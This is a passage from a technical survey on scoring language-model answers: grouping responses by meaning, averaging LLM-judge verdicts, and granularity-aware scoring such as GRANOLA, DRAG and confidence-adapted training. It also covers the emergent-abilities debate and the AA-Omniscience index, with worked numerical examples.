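A more general solution is to group the responses by meaning before counting them, as Zhang, Cai and Chen did to find faulty answer keys. Their consistency score is a version of semantic entropy with the sign reversed. Farquhar and colleagues described semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect answers that a model may have made up. If $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, it is

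$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

A group's probability can be the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to the responses in that group or, as in the consistency score, the share of responses that fall in it. Higher entropy means the responses are more spread out across the groups.

The table applies the formula to the ten responses about India's constitution, using natural logarithms.

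| Grouping | Group sizes | Winner | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Rajendra Prasad | 1.28 |
| By meaning | 6, 4 | B. R. Ambedkar | 0.67 |

Grouping responses by wording makes the model look more uncertain than it is. If all ten responses had named Ambedkar, each in different words, the entropy would be 2.30 if grouped by wording and zero if grouped by meaning.

Tan and colleagues found that a model can repeat an error in every response, so low semantic entropy doesn't show that an answer is right.

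Responses can also be grouped incorrectly. In Wang, Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. A model that made the same mistake when grouping responses would count votes for two different people together. Requiring each answer to imply the other puts a full date and the year alone in different groups, even when both are correct.

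Another method, from *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026), avoids strict groups. It converts each answer into a vector of length one, and answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then averages the vectors to find a centre and returns the answer closest to it. Suppose the six responses for Ambedkar all point in one direction and the four for Prasad point at a right angle to it. The centre is then 34 degrees from Ambedkar and 56 degrees from Prasad, so the method returns Ambedkar however his name is written.

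This method did significantly better than a vote on exact wording in 15 of 25 combinations of model and test. It still follows the majority, so when most responses agree on a wrong answer, it returns that answer.

### An LLM judge's verdicts also vary

An LLM judge may give a different verdict if asked again. When it rates a response from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each score, but evaluators usually record only the most probable one.

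In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking a judge model's most probable verdict with taking its average verdict. They gave four judge models pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The judges scored the responses separately, scored them together, or picked one, with or without explaining their reasoning first. The average verdict was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

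In the invented example below, both responses have 7 as their most probable score, so a judge that reports only that score rates them as tied. Response A has the higher average score.

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0% | 25% | 40% | 35% | 7.1 |
| Response B | 20% | 35% | 45% | 0% | 6.25 |

Such ties were common in the experiment. The next table shows results for two judges that scored each response separately, without explaining their reasoning, on the 2,985 pairs in the RewardBench test. A tie counts as half right.

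| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most probable score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy with the average score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Ties with the most probable score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the average on those ties | 72% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. For GPT-4o, the average was right on 72% of the ties, which would otherwise automatically score 50%. Ties made up 17% of the pairs, so breaking them adds about 3.7 points of the total 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

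Asking the judge to reason first often reduced the benefit of using the average score instead of the most probable one. Once the judge has written an explanation, it puts most of its probability on one score, so the two are nearly the same. When judges scored responses separately, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with the average score, but by only 1.4 with the most probable one. The smaller judges did need to reason first when picking the better of two responses without scoring them.

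With a judge that always reasons first, evaluators can recover the spread by asking for several verdicts. A majority vote would discard it again. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) propose using all the counts in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. If $c^+$ verdicts favour the first response and $c^-$ favour the second, their measure of the margin is

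$$\tfrac12\log\frac{c^++1}{c^-+1}.$$

The margin is 0.09 for a five-to-four vote and 1.15 for nine to none. The method estimates the probability of each verdict from the margin and the share of ties, using a small set of human-labelled examples. It then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where reversing a preference counts as 2 and confusing a preference with a tie counts as 1.

With verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method had a lower average error than a majority vote on all eight tasks, which covered translations and chatbot responses. On the mathematics task, the error with 12 verdicts was 0.285, compared with 0.384 for a majority vote. Some of that advantage may come from the labelled examples, which a majority vote doesn't use. But the new method also benefited more from extra verdicts. Going from four to 12 reduced its error on every task, while the majority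 vote's error rose on six of the eight.

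## Birth dates and places: wrong answers that agree on the year or country

Grouping responses by meaning doesn't help when they agree about one part of an answer and disagree about the rest. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 when the economist Mark Bils was born. The responses included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". Bils was born on December 1, 1958.

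These three dates tie in a majority vote, and exact match marks all of them wrong, even though all three contain the right year. The model would also have scored zero out of three if it had placed Bils's birth in three different centuries.

### Scoring answers at several levels

Most tests compare an answer with references at a single level of detail. The answer "1958" is marked wrong if the only reference is a full date, but it earns as much credit as the full date if "1958" is also listed as a reference.

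Yona and colleagues propose a scoring method called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question has an ordered list of reference answers, $A_1, \dots, A_\ell$, from the most specific to the least. For Bils, the list could be "December 1, 1958", "December 1958" and "1958". If $i^*$ is the first level that the model's answer matches, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbf{1}(i^*\text{ exists}),\qquad \text{informativeness}=e^{-\lambda(i^*-1)}.$$

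Both are zero if nothing matches. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit falls. At $\lambda=0.5$, for example, the credits for the three levels are 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

An answer matches a reference if the F1 score for their shared words exceeds a threshold. This rule can accept wrong answers. If someone was born in Hamburg and the reference is "Germany", the answer "Bonn, Germany" scores 0.67, so a threshold below that would accept it despite the wrong city.

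To build a test, Yona and colleagues took 12,452 existing questions of 16 kinds, such as where a person was born or who wrote a book. They had a language model write the coarser answers using short descriptions from the database Wikidata. The list for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis is "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". In a manual check of 124 questions, all the answers were true, but 6% of the questions included a trivial answer and 9% had a problem with the order of the answers. The test has no questions about dates, despite the opening example.

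Measuring similarity to the most specific reference would barely have distinguished answers that were right only at a coarser level from wrong answers. BLEURT, a widely used similarity score, averaged 0.28 for the coarser answers and 0.26 for the wrong ones.

### Merging responses instead of counting them

The same work introduces Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to produce coarser answers. DRAG samples several responses and then asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. The three dates for Bils become "1958".

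DRAG is a general procedure that samples responses and then aggregates them. Majority voting, or self-consistency, is the special case in which the aggregation step returns the most common response. With only one response, DRAG becomes ordinary decoding.

A vote counts the responses that equal an answer, while DRAG looks for an answer that every response implies. Let $r_i\Rightarrow a$ mean that response $r_i$ implies answer $a$, as "May 19, 1958" implies "1958". For $m$ responses, the merged answer is

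$$ \hat a_{\text{merge}}=\text{the most specific } a \text{ with } \sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf{1}(r_i\Rightarrow a)=m.$$

If four responses name Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin as a birthplace, the vote gives Hamburg, while merging the responses into what they all agree on gives Germany. The merged answer is safer, but it loses a correct detail if the person was born in Hamburg. More responses or a higher temperature make disagreement more likely, so the merged answer becomes less specific.

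Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with greedy decoding, majority voting, two prompts that allowed "I don't know", and a prompt that asked the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty. DRAG scored nearly 20 points higher when its answers could match a reference at any level of detail than when they had to match the most specific one. For methods that don't adjust the level of detail, such as greedy decoding, the difference was about five points.

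This 2024 result compares two ways of marking the same answers, so it doesn't mean that DRAG was 20 points more accurate than greedy decoding. For the medium-sized model, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. It gave a correct but coarser answer to about 20% of the questions, up from 5%, and declined to answer 7%. That leaves roughly 37% correct at the most specific level, compared with 45% for greedy decoding. The prompts that allowed "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model then declined to answer up to 20% of the questions.

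### The finest value that 16 of 20 responses share

DRAG has to collect several responses for every question it answers. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use repeated responses only to prepare training examples. The trained model then gives a single response, ideally at a level of detail it can support.

The questions are about the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of vital articles. The four open models are LFM2.5-1.2B, Ministral 3 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answers each question 20 times at temperature 1. A program extracts the date from each response and works out its month, year, decade and century. The training target is the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 responses share.

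Suppose that 20 responses about Bils had these counts (invented):

| Level | Most common value | Responses that imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Day | March 22, 1958 | 7 |
| Month | March 1958 | 11 |
| Year | 1958 | 17 |
| Decade | 1950s | 20 |

The target is "1958". A majority vote would return March 22, which is wrong. A merger that had to fit every response would return only "the 1950s", because three responses give a different year.

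If at least 16 responses contain a usable date but no value reaches 16 responses, the target is "I don't know". This step doesn't use the correct answer, so a target can be wrong. Ellinger and Groh rewrite the model's own responses to state the target, then train the model on the rewritten responses. They use the same procedure for places, taking each city's region, country and continent from Wikidata.

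About 5% of the training weight goes to other kinds of question from the GRANOLA test. For these, the procedure does use the reference answers. It picks the most specific one that the model gives a higher probability than 20 wrong alternatives, provided the same holds at every coarser level.

The targets differ greatly between models. Excluding "I don't know", 59% of Gemma's date targets are full dates, compared with 5% of LFM's. Another 40% of LFM's give only the century.

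Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on its own greedy answers, rewritten in the same style but without coarsening, and it did slightly worse than before. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the results that follow.

### A score for dates

GRANOLA's informativeness depends on how many levels somebody put on the list. The year is the second level if the list goes straight from day to year, but the third if it includes the month. Ellinger and Groh instead score an answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. They start from a window of 1,000 years, so an answer that narrows it no further is worth nothing. If $\Omega(\ell)$ is the width in years of an answer at level $\ell$, a right answer earns

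$$G(\ell)=\frac{\log\left(1000/\Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(1000/\tfrac{1}{365}\right)}=\frac{\log\left(1000/\Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log 365{,}000}.$$

For a year, $\Omega$ is 1, and the formula gives $6.91/12.81=0.54$ with natural logarithms. "I don't know" scores 0, and any wrong answer scores −1. For Bils, "1958" therefore scores 0.54, while "March 22, 1958" scores −1 even though its year is right.

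An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $pG-(1-p)$, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know" when $p$ is above $1/(1+G)$.

| Answer | Width in years | Score if right | Probability needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/365 | 1 | 50% |
| Month | 1/12 | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 1 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 10 | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 100 | 0.18 | 85% |

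A coarse answer scores less than a fine one when it is right, so it has to be more likely to be right to be the better choice. The better of two levels is the one with the higher $p(1+G)$. A model that is certain of the year should give the full date only if that date is more than 77% likely to be right.

For birthplaces, getting the city right scores 1, the region 0.80, the country 0.51 and the continent 0.18. These scores reflect how many of the 1,092 cities in the data are still possible given each answer.

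### Results for the four models

The main test covers people who weren't in the training data. The table gives average scores.

| Questions and model | Before training | DRAG | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LFM | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dates, Ministral | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Dates, Qwen | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Dates, Gemma | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
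| Places, LFM | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Places, Ministral | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Places, Qwen | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Places, Gemma | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Training improved the score in every row except the last, where the small fall is within sampling error.

The best fixed level is an alternative that needs no training. It takes the untrained model's answers and removes any detail finer than one chosen level. Ellinger and Groh chose the level that scored best on the test itself, which makes the method a demanding comparison. For dates, the best level was the century for LFM and the year for the other models. For places, it was the city for Gemma and the country for the others.

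Shortening Ministral's dates to the year alone raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so on more than a third of the questions the model had given a wrong date in the right year. LFM's centuries were right 87% of the time, but this is barely above the 85% needed to score better than answering "I don't know", so its score was only 0.03.

If one fixed level of specificity did as well as training, there would be little evidence that the models had learned when to be less specific. Training was clearly better than the fixed level for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places, but clearly worse for Gemma on dates. The other four differences were within sampling error.

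Training was clearly better than DRAG for LFM on both kinds of question and for Ministral on dates, while DRAG was clearly better for Ministral on places. Neither had a clear lead for Qwen or Gemma. DRAG merged 20 responses to each question, whereas the trained model gave one. DRAG depends on a model that can do the merging, and some of LFM's merged answers repeated parts of the prompt instead.

The scores for dates are more reliable than those for places. In checks of 25 responses of each kind, the program read all 25 date responses and 21 of the place responses correctly.

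### New kinds of question

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on four kinds of question left out of training: who wrote a work, who owns something, who a person married and which record label represents an artist. An LLM judge accepted any correct answer, however broad. They compared each correct answer with a generic one, such as "was written by an author", to find out how much of the gain came from broad answers.

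| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Correct and more specific than the generic answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 6.8% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% |
| Ministral | 11.6% | 36.3% | 11.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen | 20.3% | 52.8% | 20.3% | 32.8% |
| Gemma | 25.4% | 36.2% | 25.2% | 31.8% |

Qwen gained 32.5 points in accuracy, but only 12.5 points in answers more specific than the generic one. The other three models keep most of their gains on the second measure.

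The study also compares pairs of answers on correctness and detail together. A correct answer beats "I don't know", which beats a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more specific one wins. By this rule, the trained versions of the three smaller models won far more comparisons than they lost. For Qwen, the trained answer won 39% of comparisons, the original answer won 12%, and the rest were ties.

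Gemma's answers before training won 47% of comparisons and its answers after training won only 14%, although training had made it more accurate. Gemma declined to answer about half of these questions before training but only 3% afterward, and many of the new answers were wrong.

A further test, which added questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, checked whether the models became less specific where they should, on questions where the untrained model had assigned its answer a low probability. All four models gave less specific answers more often on these questions than on those where the original probability was high. The odds were higher by a factor of 1.3 (LFM on SimpleQA) to 11 (Qwen on the four new kinds of question). The pattern mostly held after adjusting for the length and specificity of the original answers, but it was less certain on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

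Long responses need a different method because each contains many facts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have a model split its response into single claims, state its confidence in each, and replace doubtful claims with less specific ones. On five models, including GPT-5.2, they compared this with a version of DRAG that merged five whole responses. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the claim-by-claim method's share of unsupported claims averaged 16 points lower on biographies and 26 points lower on other subjects.

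### Coarse answers are easier to get right

Research on the trade-off between accuracy and detail predates language models. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of uncertain quantities and found that their preferences fitted this trade-off. *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting* reports that people also adjust the detail of their answers when they answer from memory. In image recognition, Deng, Krause and colleagues point out in *Hedging Your Bets* that a program can always be right by labelling everything an "entity".

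Informativeness scores give little credit for such empty answers, but they don't rule out guessing. Yona and colleagues note that someone could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of a person with a Russian-sounding name. They also find that, with DRAG, accuracy at any level hardly falls for very obscure people and things. They take this as evidence that the model has coarse knowledge of them, but some of the correct answers could be guesses.

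One example of successful coarsening in Ellinger and Groh has the same weakness. Before training, Qwen wrongly gave Xi Jinping's birthplace as Fuping in Shaanxi; he was born in Beijing. After training, it gave "the People's Republic of China", which is correct. This answer scores 0.51, as any correct country does, though almost anyone could have guessed it.

The score for a coarse date similarly depends on the 1,000-year starting window. Someone who knows that Bils is a working economist already knows the century of his birth. If the window were that century alone, a correct decade would score 0.22 instead of 0.36, a correct year would score 0.44 instead of 0.54, and a correct century would score nothing.

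Goren and colleagues instead base a claim's value on how many people in Wikidata fit it. Of 12.4 million people, about 20,000 were born in London and 135,000 in England, which gives "born in London" a value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Naming the country instead of the city therefore keeps about 70% of the value, compared with about 50% on Ellinger and Groh's scale.

Questions that require specific answers also tend to be harder. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of specificity that needs no reference answer and runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more specific text. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29 and "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55. Across four tests and several open models, wrong answers were slightly more specific than correct ones, averaging 66.0 against 69.6. The gap was much larger for the reference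 answers, which averaged 45.8 on questions the models got wrong and 59.4 on those they got right, so excessive detail in the models' answers is only part of the explanation for their errors.

A developer could also exploit the trade-off by making a weak model vague enough to look trustworthy. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns of this and recommends reporting both how much detail a system keeps and how often the evidence supports its claims.

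### What a wrong answer costs

The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is a choice, and a different penalty can change which answer is best. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting the full date right, a 90% chance of getting the year right, and a 100% chance of getting the century right. The table gives the expected score for each answer at three penalties.

| Penalty | Full date | Year | Century | Best answer |
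|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.18 | Full date |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.18 | Year |
| 9 | −3.00 | −0.41 | 0.18 | Century |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model gains nothing by avoiding risky details unless a coarser answer is much more likely to be right. A penalty of 9 suits someone who wants an answer only if the model is at least 90% certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a confidence target in the test's instructions, with a penalty of 1 for a 50% target and 9 for a 90% target. The penalty would then be explicit to both the model and anyone reading the results.

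The penalty can also be chosen to reach a required accuracy. With a penalty of $c$, the expected score is $p(G+c)-c$, so the best answer is the one with the highest $p(G+c)$. Deng and colleagues use the same rule to choose between labels such as "kangaroo", "mammal" and "animal". They increase $c$ until the program reaches the accuracy the user asked for, and prove that under certain conditions this gives the most informative labels possible at that accuracy.

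Ellinger and Groh report scores with penalties of 1 and 0. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, so readers can work out how often each trained model gave no answer.

| Questions and model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LFM | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 30% |
| Dates, Ministral | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | 20% |
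| Dates, Qwen | 61% → 70% | 39% → 20% | 10% |
| Dates, Gemma | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% |
| Places, LFM | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 44% |
| Places, Ministral | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 62% |
| Places, Qwen | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 17% |
| Places, Gemma | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 0% |

Ministral scored higher on places after training because it declined to answer most of the questions, and it gave fewer correct answers than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, training lowers its score from 0.44 to 0.11. Training raises the score only if the penalty is more than about 0.66, or two thirds of the credit for a correct city. For LFM and Qwen, the threshold on places is a little under 0.25.

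The results for dates depend less on the penalty. Training raises the scores of LFM, Ministral and Gemma even with no penalty for errors, and it raises Qwen's score once the penalty reaches only about 0.1.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't have to make a model vaguer. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) also subtracts 1 for a wrong answer and gives 0 for declining, but it uses the score as a training reward and teaches models to give more detail. A correct answer at level $j$ of the reference list earns $1/\sqrt{j}$. In an earlier stage of training, a model that gives a correct but coarse answer learns a finer one from the list. This supplies facts the model may not have known, whereas Ellinger and Groh's date targets contain only what most of the model's own responses already had in common.

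### Agreement on the wrong year

Agreement among responses does not guarantee a correct answer at any level of detail. Ellinger and Groh collected 20 responses from Gemma about the birth of the chemist Harold Urey, and all 20 gave the year as 1898, but Urey was born in 1893. After training, Gemma's answer no longer included the day and month but still gave the wrong year.

Such errors seem to be common among Gemma's training targets. On questions held back to check the training, its date targets averaged a score of 0.26. With the same mix of days, months, years and longer periods, they would have averaged about 0.8 if all had been right. The gap implies that roughly 30% of the targets were wrong, which may help explain why the trained Gemma did worse on dates than a fixed rule that shortens every date to its year.

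Requiring more agreement would remove some of these errors. If all 20 responses had to share a value, the average score of Gemma's date targets would rise to 0.36, and the share of questions with a target would fall only from 91% to 86%. For Ministral, the same change would raise the score only from 0.45 to 0.49 and cut the share of questions with a target from 89% to 48%. Ellinger and Groh used the threshold of 16 for every model and did not train any with a stricter one.

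Requiring all 20 responses to agree would not have prevented Gemma's error about Urey. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but nothing in the responses indicated that Gemma should give only the decade. The same problem occurred with the place where Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died. All 20 responses named Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa, so only the country was right.

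## Almost right or ignorant: separating kinds of wrong answer

Gemma answered that Harold Urey was born in 1898, which differs from the correct year, 1893, by one digit. Researchers have used three kinds of test to judge whether an answer like this is a near miss, and the tests can give different results for the same answer. Counting correct digits would give it three out of four. Sorting answers into categories would probably make it incorrect, because it contradicts the correct year. The third test would show Gemma four years and check whether it picks 1893.

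### Counting correct digits

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. A prominent example was arithmetic with long numbers, where scores stayed near zero as models grew and then suddenly rose.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that exact match can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. (Schaeffer also led the 2025 study of coverage with repeated attempts.) Suppose an answer has $L$ digits and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

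$$P(\text{exact match})=p^L,\qquad \text{average number of wrong digits}=L(1-p).$$

The table applies both formulas to five-digit answers.

| Accuracy per digit | Exact answers | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5% | 3.25 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 12% | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Each row adds 15 points to the accuracy per digit and removes an average of 0.75 wrong digits per answer. The first step raises the share of exact answers by less than three points, and the last raises it by almost 45. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 0.35 per digit, the model gets about one answer in 190 right, so it is more likely than not to score zero on a test of 100 questions.

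Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to reach the right answer, and the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

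They also looked at a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% appeared under exact match or under multiple-choice marking, which is also all or nothing. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown under multiple-choice marking disappeared under the Brier score. In another experiment, they produced an artificial jump in small image models by counting an image as correct only if its error fell below a cutoff. They concluded that some reported jumps come from the measure, but that language models may still have emergent abilities.

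The digits aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. Per-digit accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many answers are near misses. If a model gets each of five digits right 80% of the time, its share of exact answers could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Every answer could have exactly one wrong digit, or four answers in five could be perfect and the fifth wrong in every digit. Both cases average one wrong digit per answer, but the wrong answers are near misses only in the first. An evaluator can tell the two apart by reporting how many answers have one wrong digit, how many have two, and so on.

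### Is a nearly right sum worth anything?

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work, replied that for many tasks only the exact answer matters. His *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) gives the example of 15 + 23. An answer of 37 may be closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but Wei argues that giving it partial credit wouldn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding the credit would be arbitrary.

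Wei is right about someone who needs the correct sum, but partial credit is more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model is missing or whether a larger one will succeed. Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be valuable if it predicted exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li makes the related objection that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when.

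The objection that counting digits is arbitrary also has some merit, because it measures how closely an answer matches the right answer as text, which can differ from how close the two numbers are. If the right answer is 378, then 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, but 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. If the right answer is 400, then 399 has no correct digits but is off by only 1.

Some jumps also remain under a smoother measure. Wei pointed to a task of writing words in phonetic symbols, where the models' loss (how improbable they find the right text) also changed abruptly with size. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the jumps "evaporate" even in the replotted figures from the 2023 work.

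In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports each side. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

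To make sure that exact match wasn't causing the split, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous version of it. If $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of example $x$, and $X$ is the set of test examples, then

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i \ell_i(x).$$

The maximum is there because one badly predicted token can spoil an answer. The models still fell into two groups. The share of successful models and their average accuracy both rose gradually with size. A developer who trains one model at each size can therefore see a real jump, from a model that failed to learn the method to one that did, even though the chance of success changes smoothly.

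The same split appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and output layer of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training text, one group of copies scored near 0% and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The first group had failed to learn the answer format, so we can infer little about their academic knowledge from their scores.

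Other work has found abrupt changes in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports them in several statistics at once, including word length and vocabulary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on models' internal workings, the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. So an evaluator who finds a jump under exact match should check the partial scores rather than assume they will be smooth.

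### A category for partly correct answers

For facts, where digits don't help much, the company Artificial Analysis instead adds a category between right and wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An LLM judge then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

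One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct because it is accurate but not at the right level of detail, while "28.0" counts as incorrect. The table adds a hypothetical answer, 24.7, and compares the marks with two other measures of closeness.

| Answer | Difference from 24.8 | Characters to add, remove or replace | Mark |
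|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 3 | Partially correct |
| 24.7 | 0.1 | 1 | Incorrect, by the written rule |
| 28.0 | 3.2 | 2 | Incorrect |

The category is for answers that are true but less exact than the question requires, such as giving only the year when asked for a date of birth. The answer "25" belongs here because someone who knew the value might round it to 25. The answer 24.7 contradicts the reference, even though it is the nearest of the three both numerically and by characters. By characters, even 28.0 is nearer than 25.

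The judge's instructions apply this idea unevenly. They count "1.75" as correct for a height of 1.73 metres, even though they require numbers to be correct to the reference's last significant figure. They count "100.2 million" as correct for 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct for 28 million because it gives more detail than the question needs. For a software feature that first appeared in version 1.5.0, they count "1.5" as incorrect. That rule is defensible because a version number has to be exact, but the instructions also describe the answer as "correct but incomplete".

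Jackson and colleagues combine the marks into the Omniscience Index. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model leaves $a$ questions unanswered, then

$$\mathrm{OI}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A correct answer adds one to the numerator, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and a partially correct answer adds nothing, just like no answer. The other two main scores also treat partially correct answers and missing answers alike. Accuracy is $c/(c+p+i+a)$, and the hallucination rate is $i/(p+i+a)$, the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

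Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, 30 incorrectly and 10 partly correctly, and leaves 20 unanswered. Its index is 10, its accuracy 40% and its hallucination rate 50%. If it had left the 10 partly correct answers blank, none of the three scores would change. If the judge had marked them incorrect, the index would fall to 0 and the hallucination rate would rise to 67%. Partly correct answers therefore avoid the penalty for wrong ones, but the scores don't show how many there were.

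When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones. The new version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). On November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones, so easier questions can't explain the rise from 4.8 to 54.

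Applying the formulas in reverse to the published scores gives the share of each kind of answer. The figures below are approximate because those scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 questions | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 questions | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 questions | 59% | 5% | 37% |

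Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon has the higher index because it gives far fewer incorrect answers. The last column could consist mostly of careful refusals or include many answers like "25", and readers can't tell which from the three scores. Publishing $p$ and $a$ separately would fix this and require no extra grading, since the judge already records both.

The test also uses only one response per question. Jackson and colleagues justify this by repeating the test ten times for a sample of models. The index changed very little, with a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. But averages over thousands of questions are stable even when individual answers aren't. If a model flipped at random between right and wrong on 900 of the 6,000 questions and never changed its other answers, the standard deviation would still be 0.005.

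### Offering the model the options

A model can know something about a fact and still give an answer that looks nothing like the right one. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) tests for such partial knowledge by asking the question again with four options. It uses 2,256 facts from Wikidata, such as a person's citizenship or the language of a film. Each fact has one of 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports.

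Four open models first answered each question without options, using greedy decoding, and then answered it with four options in four different orders. Rana calls a wrong first answer a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of the four orders, and a gap otherwise.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Near misses among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 60% |
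| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 6% |

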